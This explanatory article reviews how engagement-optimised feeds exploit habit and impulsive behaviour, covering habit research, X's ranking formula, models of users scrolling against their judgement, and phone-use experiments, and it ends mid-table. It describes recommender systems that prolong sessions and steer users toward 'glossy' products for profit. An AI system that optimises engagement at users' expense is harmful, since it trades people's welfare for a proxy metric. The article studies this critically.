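# How engagement-optimising systems exploit habit and low-deliberation behaviour

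## Habit, deliberation and systems trained on behaviour

Engagement is recorded behaviour on a digital service, such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits. Companies that run feeds, video apps and chatbots often train or tune their software to increase predicted or measured engagement. This is called engagement optimisation, and it is most familiar in recommender systems, which select and order the items a user sees. Much of the behaviour these systems learn from is habitual or inattentive, so a system can change what people do without persuading them of anything. Researchers, philosophers, regulators and courts disagree about how often this happens, whether it is wrong and what to do about it.

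Someone might open an app to read a friend's message, but the app starts on a short video, then plays another, and twenty minutes later the message is still unread. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a study of social media sessions that people regret, calls this pattern intent drift. One participant had opened an app to look up something important, but saw a screen of short videos instead and "ended up getting caught in it."

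Someone who spends twenty minutes scrolling through a video feed may have decided to stop after the first video and carried on anyway, or may never have considered stopping. The feed overrides a decision only in the first case. The app's logs would look the same in both, but the remedies differ. Someone who repeatedly decides to stop and fails needs help keeping to that decision, while someone who never considered stopping may only need a pause in which to decide. Theorists have modelled users who scroll against their own judgement, and philosophers disagree about whether influencing people who are not making a decision counts as manipulation.

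Many cases fall in between. Participants in the study knew that they drifted, and one wanted to disable Instagram's Reels altogether, which is a reflective preference, meaning what a person wants on consideration. The participant could hold this preference continuously and still make no decision when the next video starts.

### How a habit forms, and how to tell

A habit is a learned link between a cue and a response, which triggers the response with little thought. It forms when a person repeatedly does something in the same setting and something pleasant follows. Eventually the setting alone prompts the act, and the person no longer needs to have the reason in mind. *What is habit and how can it be used* (Gardner, Rebar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who reaches for the phone whenever a notification arrives. On its account, the cue produces an impulse that competes with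 any others present, including one that comes from an intention to leave the phone alone. If nothing opposes the impulse, the person acts on it. If they resist, they are likely to feel a growing, conscious urge. The same habit can therefore operate without a decision or override one, depending on what else is on the person's mind.

A feed's rewards are irregular, since most notifications and videos are forgettable but occasionally one is very good. CFG's *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, a think-tank report, compares this to a slot machine and cites behavioural research in which variable rewards strengthen learning and habit formation. The usual explanation is that if every check were rewarded, a single unrewarded one would be a sign that something had changed. When rewards are unpredictable, an unrewarded check gives people little information about the next,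 so they keep checking through long stretches without a reward. The comparison with feeds is plausible, but CFG draws it from research on reward in general and reports no test that varied the rewards of a real feed.

Infinite scroll and autoplay also leave feeds without a stopping point like the last page of a newspaper. Rixen, Meinhardt and colleagues followed 46 people for a week and found that most of their reasons for ending a social media session came from their surroundings rather than the app. They describe inner loops within a session and an outer habitual loop around them.

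Frequent behaviour isn't necessarily habit, since a person can decide afresh every morning to read the same newspaper. The classic laboratory test for habit checks whether a behaviour continues once the reward is no longer wanted. An animal learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter feeds it until it no longer wants the food, then returns it to the lever. If it keeps pressing, the response no longer depends on wanting the food. Gardner and colleagues report that this persistence, common in animals, does not reliably replicate in people outside the laboratory. This leaves a gap in the case against feeds, because the popular notion of a bad habit is one that continues after it stops being rewarding.

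Field researchers mostly infer habit from indirect signs. When people have often repeated an act in a stable setting, their past behaviour predicts their future behaviour better than their stated intentions do, and researchers treat this as one sign of habit. Another sign is how automatic people say an act felt. Researchers have not agreed on a single measure. *The Situated Assessment Method (SAM2)* defines habit by how regularly a person does something when the occasion arises, so it counts attending mass every Christmas Eve as no less habitual than switching off the lights on leaving a room.

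### How much of the day is habit?

Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002), in *Habits in Everyday Life*, gave students at Texas A&M University a watch that chimed every hour. At each chime the students wrote down what they were doing and thinking, how often they had done it in the past month, and whether they usually did it in the same place. Seventy students kept the diary for one day and another 209 for two. The researchers counted a behaviour as a habit if the student did it just about every day and usually in the same location. By that rule, habits made up 35% of behaviours in the smaller study and 43% in the larger one, where students could list several things they were doing at once.

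This rule would count deliberate newspaper reading as a habit, so the students' reports of what they were thinking matter more than the headline percentages. During habits, students were thinking about something else 60% of the time in the smaller study and 51% in the larger, compared with 29% and 36% during other behaviour. Repetition in a stable place does seem to go with less thought about the act, but students were still thinking about what they were doing in at least 40% of the habitual cases. Neal, Wood and Quinn (2006), in *Habits a repeat performance*, put the share of behaviour that is habitual at about 45% across student and community samples, but that figure also counts things people repeat in the same place almost every day, some of which surely involve thought.

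In *How habitual is everyday life?*, Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) asked about automaticity directly, prompting 105 adults in the UK and Australia six times a day for a week. They distinguished whether habit started a behaviour from whether habit carried it through, which earlier estimates had combined. Habit started 65% of behaviours and carried through 88%, but 76% of behaviours also matched what the person intended. At least 41% of behaviours were therefore both started by habit and intended, and at most 24% were started by habit but not intended. These figures imply that most behaviours started by habit were also intended.

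The percentages are softer than they look. McLaurin, Gardner and colleagues (2024), in *Do people rely more on habits when sleepy?*, who appear to have drawn on the same 105 volunteers, describe the procedure. Participants, whom the researchers recruited through social media posts, got a text message and had half an hour to respond. They rated from 1 to 7 whether they had decided on the behaviour "automatically" and "without thinking". The average rating was 4.34, close to the middle of the scale, so any percentage that comes out of such ratings will depend a good deal on where one draws the line. (People also acted a little more from habit when they were sleepier than usual for them, which may be of interest to anyone who scrolls in bed, though sleepiness accounted for only about 2% of the variation.)

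The method misses some behaviour. A ten-second glance at a lock screen will rarely coincide with one of six daily prompts, and these prompts arrived on the phone, which is an awkward tool for sampling phone habits. *Dynamic representations of theory testing in physical activity using ecological momentary assessment* raises the deeper problem that asking people to reflect on an automatic act may interrupt its automaticity. Neither estimate is about feeds in particular, and the 2002 diaries predate the smartphone.

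### Fast and slow thinking

Psychologists often distinguish two systems of thinking. System 1 is quick, automatic and relies on rules of thumb, while System 2 is slow, takes effort and does the reasoning. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, applies this distinction to recommender systems. Lerman argues that fast reactions are easier to predict than considered judgements because they come sooner, occur more often and vary less from person to person. Software trained to predict behaviour will therefore get best at predicting reactive behaviour, and a feed built on those predictions will prompt more of it, even if nobody at the company intends this. The paper offers the argument as a framework and a research agenda, so it is best read as a hypothesis about where the bias towards reactive behaviour comes from.

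The main criticism of the two-system picture is that it groups together properties that don't always occur together. An act can be quick but intended, or effortful but unplanned. Gardner and colleagues call the choice between "habitual" and "intentional" a false dichotomy. For example, a person may decide to take a shower and then wash automatically, or step in out of habit and then wash with care. *Some habits are more work than others* (2025) similarly found that complex behaviours drew on deliberate self-regulation even when habit had started them. The overlap in the figures from Rebar and colleagues is also consistent with this criticism.

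Lerman's argument can still hold despite this criticism, because it requires only that low-deliberation behaviour (action with little or no weighing of reasons, whether from habit, impulse or inattention) be easier to predict than other behaviour. It does not require two separate mental systems. The criticism does rule out treating System 2 as the real person and System 1 as an intruder. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) makes this point in a dialogue between invented technology executives. One says that people identify with their reflective side but that the other side usually gets its way. A libertarian colleague asks who he is to say which side represents what people really want.

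### From a response to a ranking

The same libertarian gives the industry's traditional answer, which is to look at behaviour and conclude that if people keep watching cat videos, the algorithm got it right. *Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that engineers found behavioural signals far more plentiful than ratings and free of the ambiguity of rating scales, so platforms converged on signals such as dwell time (how long someone lingers on an item), completion, shares and comments. *Recommended Selves* (2026) counters with the economist Amartya Sen's argument from the 1970s that observing someone's choices is not enough to establish their preferences, and that one also needs sources such as introspection and discussion.

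The most open example of how these systems work is X (2026), the social network formerly called Twitter, which has published code and documentation for its For You feed. In slightly simplified form, the feed works as follows.

1. The system fetches the user's recent history: what they liked, replied to, shared and so on.
2. It collects candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from a search across the whole network. Filters throw out duplicates, old posts, blocked accounts and posts the user has already seen.
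3. For each remaining post, a neural network estimates the probability that this user will take each of fifteen actions. The list includes liking, replying, clicking and dwelling, and also blocking the author and reporting the post.
4. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results: score = Σ (weight × probability of the action). Actions that signal dislike have negative weights.
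5. It adjusts the scores, for instance to stop one author from filling the feed, sorts the posts and shows the top ones. Whatever the user does next goes into the history for step 1.

Engineers also periodically retrain such networks on what users did, a slower kind of learning in which responses to earlier rankings shape later predictions. Lerman describes this as a loop from behaviour to data to algorithm to exposure and back to behaviour.

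The network in step 3 only makes forecasts. People choose the weights in step 4, which determine what the feed optimises for. PPC Land, a trade publication, reported in *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) that X's January release left out the values of these weights. Twitter's 2023 release had included them. In *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, read them as making a like worth half a retweet, a reply worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answers worth 75.

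The fifteen actions also differ in how much thought they take. Writing a reply takes some thought, even if the reply is angry, while dwelling takes none. Blocking an author or pressing "not interested" requires a small decision that a user scrolling out of habit doesn't make. The system may therefore record only dwell time from a person twenty minutes into a session they never chose, and count it as satisfaction.

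The choice of target can change which video a feed shows. In an invented example, viewers watch video A for 45 seconds on average, and 30% of them call it worthwhile when asked. They watch video B for 25 seconds, and 70% call it worthwhile. A feed with one slot would show A if its target were watch time and B if its target were the share of viewers who call a video worthwhile. It could also combine the two targets by counting each "worthwhile" answer as a set number of extra seconds.

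| What the score counts | Video A | Video B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds watched | 45 | 25 | A |
| Share calling it worthwhile | 30% | 70% | B |
| Seconds, plus 20 per "worthwhile" | 51 | 39 | A |
| Seconds, plus 100 per "worthwhile" | 75 | 95 | B |

With a bonus of *v* seconds, A scores 45 + 0.3*v* and B scores 25 + 0.7*v*, so they tie when *v* is 50. A company will show A if it values a viewer's approval at less than 50 seconds of their attention, and B if it values it at more. The videos, the viewers and the accuracy of the predictions are the same in every row. Over a thousand showings, A brings in 12.5 hours of watching and 300 satisfied viewers, against just under 7 hours and 700 for B, so a business that sells advertising by the minute has a reason to prefer A.

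Viewers' answers about what is "worthwhile" don't establish that B is what they really want. These answers are stated preferences, what people say they want when asked, and Lyngs and colleagues point out that they shift with how and when the question is asked. Someone may call a documentary worthwhile because it sounds better than admitting they wanted to watch cats. A's average watch time of 45 seconds also doesn't show that anyone lacked self-control. Some viewers were enjoying themselves, some were trying to stop, and some had not thought about it, but the average doesn't distinguish between them.

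If the company does rank by seconds, A and videos like it get more showings, and the sessions they prolong supply more of the data for the next round of training. Long, drifting sessions probably supply more of this data than their number suggests. Terzimehić, Bemmann and colleagues, in *A Mixed-Method Exploration into the Mobile Phone Rabbit Hole*, logged 14,395 phone sessions from 21 people over two weeks and found that the "rabbit hole" sessions were significantly longer and contained more interaction than the others. A visit in which someone reads the friend's message and leaves contributes almost nothing. Each long session also repeats the same response to the same cue, which is how the habit of opening the app forms.

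## A model of a user who keeps scrolling against their own judgement

A company could rank videos by watch time with good intentions if it believed that people watch what they value. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) study a platform whose only goal is to make its users better off, but which can observe only what they do. They compare it to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

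Kleinberg and colleagues' model, published in *Management Science* in 2023, splits the user into two decision-makers. The impulsive side reacts to the item on the screen and never looks ahead. The reflective side weighs the session against whatever else the user could be doing. Kleinberg and colleagues call them system 1 and system 2, after the two-system theory in psychology, but the mathematics doesn't depend on that theory, so the usual criticisms of it do little to weaken the model.

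### A message, then some videos

Suppose the person who opened an app to read a friend's message has an impulsive side that, after each item, goes on to another with probability p, whatever the item was worth. The person always sees one item, sees a second with probability p and a third with probability p², so the expected number of items is 1 + p + p² + … = 1/(1 − p). That is 2 items when p is 0.5 and 10 when p is 0.9. The number rises steeply as p approaches 1, so raising p from 0.9 to 0.95 adds another 10 items.

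Now suppose the message is worth 6 to the reader and the videos after it are worth nothing on reflection. Each item takes a minute, which the reader could have spent on something worth 1.

| p | Expected items | Value of the message | Value of the time spent | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6 | 10 | −4 |

As p goes from 0 to 0.8, engagement rises fivefold and the reader loses four-fifths of the benefit. At 0.9, a reader who could foresee the ten minutes would not open the app. Use would therefore climb until the average run reached six items, and then collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues call quitting in this way going "cold turkey", and observe that people who announce they are deleting an account are often the heaviest users.

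### The full model

Most people want more than one item from a visit, so the full model uses three numbers for the content and a fourth for the user's alternatives.

- **v̄** is the average value of an item to the reflective side while its interest lasts.
- **q** is the content's span: the probability, after each item, that the reflective side still wants more. Once its interest ends, further items are worth nothing to it.
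- **p** is the content's "moreishness", the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive side. (Formally, item t gives the impulsive side a value u_t, and p is the chance that u_t is above zero.)
- **W** is the outside option, the value of what the user could otherwise do in the time one item takes.

If an item appeals to the impulsive side, the user moves straight to the next one, whatever the reflective side would prefer. Otherwise, the reflective side decides, and the user stays only if that side is still interested. The reflective side also decides whether to open the app, and does so only if the whole session, including the part it won't control, looks better on average than the outside option.

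While the user's interest lasts, it makes no difference which side is in charge, because both carry on. By the same sum as before, this part of the session averages 1/(1 − q) items, and each has a net value of v̄ − W. Then comes an overrun, which continues until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive side. That item may be the one already on the screen, in which case the overrun has no length at all, so its average is p/(1 − p) items. Each of them costs W and gives nothing back. Adding the two parts gives the expected length of a session, E[T], and its expected net value, E[S]:

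E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

E[S] = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If E[S] is negative, the user stays away and both are zero. When q is 0, the model reduces to the case of the friend's message. The overrun is a self-control problem in the ordinary sense, a gap between how much someone does something and how much they would choose in advance to do it.

Raising q or p makes sessions longer, but q adds value (as long as v̄ exceeds W) and p takes it away. With v̄ = 3 and W = 1:

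| Content | q | p | Average session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 items | 3 |
| Holds the user's interest for longer | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 items | 7 |
| Harder to put down | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 items | 1 |

A company that tracks session length would record the two changes as equal successes. If it kept raising p, it would get the longest sessions at p = 0.8, where they average six items and the user gains nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the platform can vary only p, the most engaging feed always leaves the user indifferent between using the app and giving it up, because sessions keep getting longer as p rises until the user quits.

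A real platform can seldom change p alone, since content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v̄ = 2 + 2p, with q at 0.5 and W at 1. The user's net value is 2 when p is 0, rises to 3 when p is 0.5, and falls to 0 when p is about 0.84, where engagement peaks. This user is therefore better off with a moderate amount of moreishness than with none.

Engagement can also mislead when the user has perfect self-control. Someone fixing a tap may watch a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. The series has a higher q and a lower v̄, and p can be zero throughout. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content differs from the most valuable, the most engaging content must either be more moreish or, like the series, have a longer span and lower value. A long session that did the user little good is therefore weak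 evidence of a self-control problem.

### What a company could change, and what it could learn

In the model, autoplay raises p because it gives the reflective side fewer chances to step in. A suggested break does the opposite. Someone who is still interested will carry on after the break, but someone who has scrolled past the point where they wanted to stop will leave. Breaks should therefore hardly affect sessions on a feed people enjoy, but greatly shorten sessions on one they struggle to stop scrolling.

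This prediction ignores the difference between a person who is trying to stop and one who hasn't considered it. In the model, both are in the overrun and both leave as soon as the reflective side takes over. In practice, the person who is trying to stop might read the prompt, agree with it and swipe past. *Can't Stop* (2026) has some evidence on this from 104 people, whose phones interrupted them after 15 minutes of scrolling through short videos. Those with low self-control or high impulsivity responded best to a plain pop-up suggesting a break, while the kind of prompt mattered less for everyone else. Impulsive people therefore seem to respond to an interruption, but a comparison between prompts can't show how long they would have scrolled without one.

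The effect of menus is harder to judge, because having to choose the next video interrupts the impulsive side, but every thumbnail is another temptation. If each thumbnail has an independent 20% chance of triggering an impulsive click, a menu of five has a 67% chance of triggering at least one. The best option also tends to improve as the menu grows. Kleinberg and colleagues find that maximising engagement tends to produce longer menus than are good for the user. They also construct a case where it produces shorter ones, because a user wary of getting drawn in becomes choosier.

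A platform cannot tell from session length alone whether p or q has risen, but it might be able to tell from other data. If sessions get longer while fewer people visit, p has probably risen. The platform could also ask people how long they meant to stay. In the last row of the table, users want two items and watch five, and an overrun of three implies that p is 0.75. Satisfaction surveys help too, because a very long session is most likely caused by whichever is larger, p or q. If people rate their longest sessions worst, p is probably larger. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using the scarce survey answers to find where watch time can be trusted, rather than to rank everything.

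*System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta, 2024) uses return visits to distinguish what users value from what merely holds their attention. This makes sense if the user's reflective side decides when to open the app. If a notification triggers a habit instead, the return visit is also impulsive, and counting it as approval repeats the mistake of treating impulsive behaviour as evidence of what users value. Kleinberg and colleagues leave habit formation out of their model and name it as a subject for later work.

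Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, combine clicks with ratings. They assume that people give more weight to an item's lasting value when rating it than when choosing it, so they infer how tempting it is from the difference between clicks and ratings. One of them once rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returned it unwatched four months later. Because recommending a worthy film is useless if nobody watches it, their system weighs a film's value against the chance that the user will pick it over the alternatives. It might suggest an entertaining science programme to someone who would otherwise be gambling online. For a student avoiding exam revision, it might suggest something dull enough that they go back to revising. The system outperformed other recommenders in simulations, including one built on real film ratings, but the researchers had to simulate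 the clicks, and the simulated users behaved as the system's model assumed.

Users can also try to train the feed. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user whose reflective side decides whether to start an item and whose impulsive side decides how long to stay. If tempting items hold someone for ten minutes and useful ones for two, they must refuse more than four in five of the tempting items before an engagement-maximising algorithm switches to the useful ones. Refusing is a sacrifice now and brings a benefit only later, so only people who plan far enough ahead will do it. The rest end up with the feed that best serves the algorithm's objective. Shirali shows that a signal of disinterest that takes slight effort, such as an extra click, greatly reduces how far ahead users need to plan.

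### Paying for one more episode

*Just One More Clip* (Bao, 2025) is the closest thing to a field test. It studies an American mobile drama with 80 one-minute episodes, which viewers unlocked with tokens. Tokens were cheaper in large packages, so someone who planned to watch to the end should have bought a large one, and buying a small one suggests that the viewer planned to watch only a little. By this measure, people who bought at least one package meant to watch for 28 minutes but watched for 51. About 39% of them spent more than they needed to, and the average overpayment was $5.51.

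A viewer might also buy a small package to find out whether the drama is any good, which is sensible and not a failure of self-control. Bao partly answers this objection. Among people who had already bought the smallest package, 69% bought again at the next opportunity, and this pattern held regardless of how many episodes they had seen. Someone sampling a drama should have decided by episode 40. But a cliffhanger could still give them a new reason to continue, so the 23 extra minutes are better read as a model-dependent estimate than as a direct measurement.

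Bao then fitted a model of temptation to the purchases. Bao estimates the pull of the next few episodes at 19 cents a minute, lasting 4.7 minutes on average. By the same estimates, the average viewer gained a net 33 cents from the whole series and would have gained 78 cents without temptation. In simulations, a two-minute advertising break before each purchase raised the average gain from 33 cents to 44. Bao also estimates that self-control problems on TikTok cost its American users $10.2 billion a month, but TikTok's viewers don't buy tokens, so this estimate lacks the evidence of viewers' intentions that token purchases provide.

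*Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) uses only simulated users, whose behaviour mixes habitual responses with planning. When the recommender maximised engagement, most users who found nearly all content addictive fell into overuse, while those who found little of it addictive gradually left. Adding a second module that discouraged long sessions reduced overuse, but many users left over time. Training both modules on every interaction kept more users at a moderate level of use.

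### Users who are wrong about what they are getting

People can also give a platform too much time or money without any lapse of self-control. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) describes users who reason carefully from misleading experience. A platform offers one product at a time, and each is either good (worth 1) or bad (worth 0). The user believes with probability μ that the product is good, and the platform charges μ, the most the user will pay. Bad news about a bad product normally arrives at a rate γ and reveals that it is bad. But some bad products are "glossy" and produce no bad news until the gloss wears off, which happens at a rate ρ, or after 1/ρ on average. Examples include mobile games that have sophisticated graphics and let new players win early. While a glossy product produces no bad news, the user becomes more confident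 that it is good and pays more for it, although it is worth nothing.

If the platform knows no more than the user, it offers whatever the user thinks best and switches when bad news comes. With data on similar users, it can also tell which products are glossy to begin with. Suppose a player thinks game A is 60% likely to be good and game B 55%, and the platform knows that B is glossy. If the gloss will be gone in a day, the platform does better to steer the player towards A, since B will soon disappoint. If the gloss will last for months, B is the safer choice for the platform, because A might turn out to be bad tomorrow. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the platform's data help users when gloss fades quickly (large ρ) and harm them when it fades slowly (small ρ). Profits rise in both cases, so they are no better a guide to users' welfare than session length. When gloss lasts and the platform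 already has many products, adding more makes users worse off, because it gives the platform more glossy ones to choose from.

The harm depends on users not realising what the platform knows. If they did, they could treat any unexpected offer as a warning, and the platform could no longer exploit its information. Explaining the system to users would therefore help here, but it wouldn't help the scroller in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, who already knows how the session will go and still can't leave. A pause helps that scroller but not a player who is mistaken and content.

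### The case that people use what they value

Economists who rely on revealed preference, the principle that choices show what people value, can accept this mathematics and still defend the feed. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, people open the app only if the session is worth it on average, including the time they spend scrolling longer than they intended. Someone who has used TikTok every evening for three years knows how those evenings go, and could have deleted the app in seconds but hasn't. A critic who calls the time wasted is comparing it with an ideal evening, while the user is comparing it with the evening they would otherwise have had. Regret doesn't prove the time was wasted, since people also regret desserts they would order again.

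There is also evidence that recommendation systems can benefit users. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, in which personalised rankings left consumers substantially better off than a list of bestsellers did, though the gains were uneven. Bao also finds that the average viewer was better off despite temptation. Kleinberg and colleagues themselves prove that if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement gives users nearly the best result possible. A critic of a particular feed therefore has to show that it doesn't meet those conditions.

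This is a good argument that regular users are better off with the feed than without it, but it doesn't show that they have the feed they would choose. The user in the last row of the table gains 1 from each session and keeps coming back, though the starting content would have given them 3. Competition might supply the better feed. A company that charged for access would have a reason to offer it, since a user with foresight would pay up to 3 for it and only 1 for the current feed. *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev and Jiménez-Durán) reaches a similar conclusion: advertising can make it profitable to show harmful content that keeps people on the platform, and subscriptions remove that incentive unless users join mainly because others have. *Contestability and the Optimal Regulation of Social Media Platforms* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2025)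 gives less reason to expect competition to help. In its model, some users ignore the harm when they pick a platform, and users are better off when everyone joins the incumbent than when some go elsewhere.

The defence depends mainly on foresight. If people underestimate p, they can open an app every day and end up worse off every time. Bao assumes that viewers don't foresee their own temptation, and estimates that 48% of them ended up worse off from watching. *Digital Addiction* attributes 31% of social media use to self-control problems and finds that people are only partly aware of these problems. Habit also weakens the defence, because a person who opens the app on cue hasn't judged whether the session is worthwhile.

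The defence also treats the outside option as fixed, but other people's use of the app may have made it worse. If all of a student's friends are on Instagram, an evening without it is lonelier than it would have been before Instagram existed. Suppose this halves W in the last row of the table. The net value of a session then rises from 1 to 3.5, although the feed hasn't improved. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, ran experiments with college students and found that TikTok and Instagram had positive value by the standard measure but negative value once they counted the effects on non-users. Many active users would have preferred the platforms not to exist.

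Kleinberg and colleagues count only the reflective side's values as the user's welfare. This assumption favours the critics because it ignores any pleasure the impulsive side takes in the overrun. If each video in the overrun gave a minute's worth of enjoyment, the loss would disappear and the last row of the table would show a net value of 4 instead of 1. Researchers can't tell from watch time whether the user enjoyed those videos, or settle by survey how much that enjoyment should count.

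## An experiment on how much phone use people want to avoid

An experimenter can find out how much of their phone use people want to avoid by offering them ways to use their phones less and seeing who accepts. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song did this in 2020 for *Digital Addiction* (*American Economic Review*, 2022). They recruited American adults with Android phones through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that didn't mention phone use, and the final sample was 1,933 people. Everyone installed Phone Dashboard, an app that recorded every five seconds which app was on the screen.

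The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, but not TikTok. The researchers call all six social media, although people also use browsers to pay bills and check the weather. Participants averaged 153 minutes a day on these apps before the treatments began.

### A payment and a set of limits

The researchers randomly chose a quarter of the participants and offered them money to use the six apps less. For three weeks, these participants earned $50 for every hour they cut from their average daily use, up to $150, or $2.50 for each hour avoided. They learned about the payment three weeks before the payment period started.

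In a separate randomisation, 60% of participants got a feature in Phone Dashboard that let them set a daily time limit for any app. Changes took effect only the next day, so nobody could raise a limit mid-session. When the time ran out, the app closed. Some participants could then get more time at once, others had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes for it, and others couldn't extend the limit at all. The surveys encouraged people to set limits that matched their ideal use, but setting them was optional.

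Participants also predicted their future use, with a small reward for accuracy. They then made choices between sums of money and access to the payment scheme or the limits. The researchers carried out the choices of a few randomly selected people, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly.

| Treatment | Period | Reduction in minutes a day | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | The three paid weeks | 56 | 50 to 62 |
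| Payment | First three weeks afterwards | 19 | 14 to 25 |
| Payment | Next three weeks | 12 | 7 to 18 |
| Limits | First three weeks | 24 | 20 to 28 |

The limits stayed available for 12 weeks and reduced use by an average of 22 minutes a day over that time, or 16%.

### Habit, temptation and foresight

The payment had been assigned at random, and once it ended, neither group had a financial reason to stay off their apps. The people who had received it still used the apps less, so three weeks of lower use must have reduced how much they wanted to use them afterwards. Economists call this habit formation, meaning that using something today raises demand for it tomorrow. Psychologists use "habit" more narrowly. The economists' term would also cover someone who used Instagram less because their friends had stopped messaging them there, or because they had discovered podcasts. The researchers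 acknowledge that they can't tell these explanations apart. Habit formation in this sense is not in itself harmful, since it also describes someone learning to enjoy the piano.

People's use of the limits is evidence that they knew they had a self-control problem, because someone who expects to stick to their plans has no use for a tool that can only restrict them. Of those offered the limits, 89% set at least one that would have reduced their earlier use, and 78% still had such limits more than three weeks after the last survey. On average, people gave up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

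Some of the initial uptake came from participants doing what the researchers seemed to want, but this is a poor explanation for people turning down money or keeping their limits for weeks. The encouragement probably mattered, since only 5% of the people who took the first survey already used an app to limit their phone use. (The researchers excluded them.) The limits participants chose would have cut 53 minutes a day from their earlier use across all apps. The actual reduction was much smaller, mainly because people kept asking for more time.

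Errors in people's predictions of their own phone use show how much of the problem they are unaware of. Participants with neither treatment underestimated their use over the next three weeks by about 6 minutes a day (95% interval 4.5 to 7.7), or 4%. The limits had reduced use by 24 minutes a day, so the researchers infer that people fail to foresee about a quarter of their own temptation. This somewhat supports the argument that regular users of feeds know what they are getting. But the surveys told people their recent average just before asking for a prediction, and a daily average is easier to forecast than how long the next look at the phone will last.

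People expecting a payment in three weeks could have made it easier to earn by cutting their phone use early. According to the researchers' model, people who took full account of habit would have cut their use by about 16 minutes a day in advance, but in the second half of the wait, participants cut it by 2 minutes a day. Their predictions of how long the payment's effect would last were roughly right, so they knew that using less now would make it easier to use less later, but they mostly didn't act on this.

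### How 24 minutes becomes 31%

The estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use comes from a model, and about half of it is extrapolation. In the model, a person's use in each three-week period depends partly on a "habit stock", a running total of past use in which older periods count for less:

s(next) = ρ × (s + x)

Here s is the stock, x is use in the current period and ρ is the share of the stock and use that carries over. Each minute in the stock adds λ minutes to use. The payment cut use by 56 minutes, so in the next period the stock was lower by 56ρ and use by 56λρ. Use fell by 19 minutes in that period, so λρ is about 0.34. Combining this with the 12-minute reduction in the last period gives ρ ≈ 0.30 and λ ≈ 1.15.

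The researchers next assume that the limits remove all temptation, so that the 24 minutes they saved in the first three weeks are the direct effect of self-control problems. If temptation disappeared for good, the habit stock would shrink as well. A permanent cut of one minute lowers the stock by ρ/(1 − ρ), or 0.43 minutes, and therefore lowers use by a further 0.49. This second cut lowers the stock again, and so on:

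24.3 × (1 + 0.49 + 0.49² + …) = 24.3 ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

Dividing 48 by the original 153 minutes gives 31%. Without the habit multiplier, the figure would be 16%.

The experiment's results give a reason to doubt the multiplier. Under the same equations, the effect of the limits should grow from 24 minutes a day to about 41 in the last three weeks of the 12-week study, but it had shrunk to 19 by the final week. The researchers note this discrepancy and suggest that people may have lost the motivation to keep to their limits, or that habits respond differently to prices and to self-control tools. Either could be true, but in both cases the long-run figure of 48 minutes is an extrapolation from one treatment to another. The interval for λ is also wide, from 0.6 to 3.3.

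Other assumptions probably make the estimate too low. People could get round most of the limits by waiting, so the limits can't have removed all temptation. The sample was younger, more educated and more female than the national population, and reweighting it raises the estimate, as do most alternative versions of the model. The model also ignores the possibility that one person's use draws in their friends, which would raise the estimate further. It assumes that demand responds linearly to price. The data come from the first months of the pandemic, before short videos spread to most platforms. The 16% figure depends less on the model, but about half of the time the limits saved went to other apps on the phone.

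The effect varied widely between participants. A 2026 policy brief by the *Digital Addiction* researchers put it at under 10 minutes a day for 22% of them and over 100 minutes for 13%.

They also put a dollar value on the unwanted use. The payment of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes a day, so a charge of about $1.09 an hour should cut it by 24 minutes, to the level people would choose in advance. The loss rises from almost nothing on the first unwanted minute to a rate of $1.09 an hour on the last, so it averages half that rate. Over 24 minutes, this comes to 22 cents a day, or $4.62 in three weeks, which is close to the $4.20 people would give up for the limits. Across 254 million American users, the loss is $20.3 billion a year. The brief compares this with estimates that a single platform provides its American users with $50 billion to over $300 billion of value a year.

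### Paying for everyone to leave

All these calculations treat each user separately, so they leave out what a user loses by staying off a platform while everyone else is on it. Bursztyn and colleagues measured this loss in 2023 experiments with American college students.

Students who used TikTok or Instagram answered three questions about deactivating their accounts for four weeks. They said how much they would need to be paid to do it alone, and how much they would need if the researchers had asked all the other participating students at their university to do the same. They also said whether they would pay, or need to be paid, to have all of these students deactivate, themselves included. Some answers could have real consequences. For the first question, a computer would draw an offer, and a student could get the deal only if they had asked for no more than that amount, so students who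 exaggerated risked missing a deal they would have wanted. The third choice would take effect only if the researchers recruited over two-thirds of a university's students, and in the Instagram experiment students put the chance of this at about 45% on average.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, give these average answers from users:

| Who deactivates | TikTok | Instagram |
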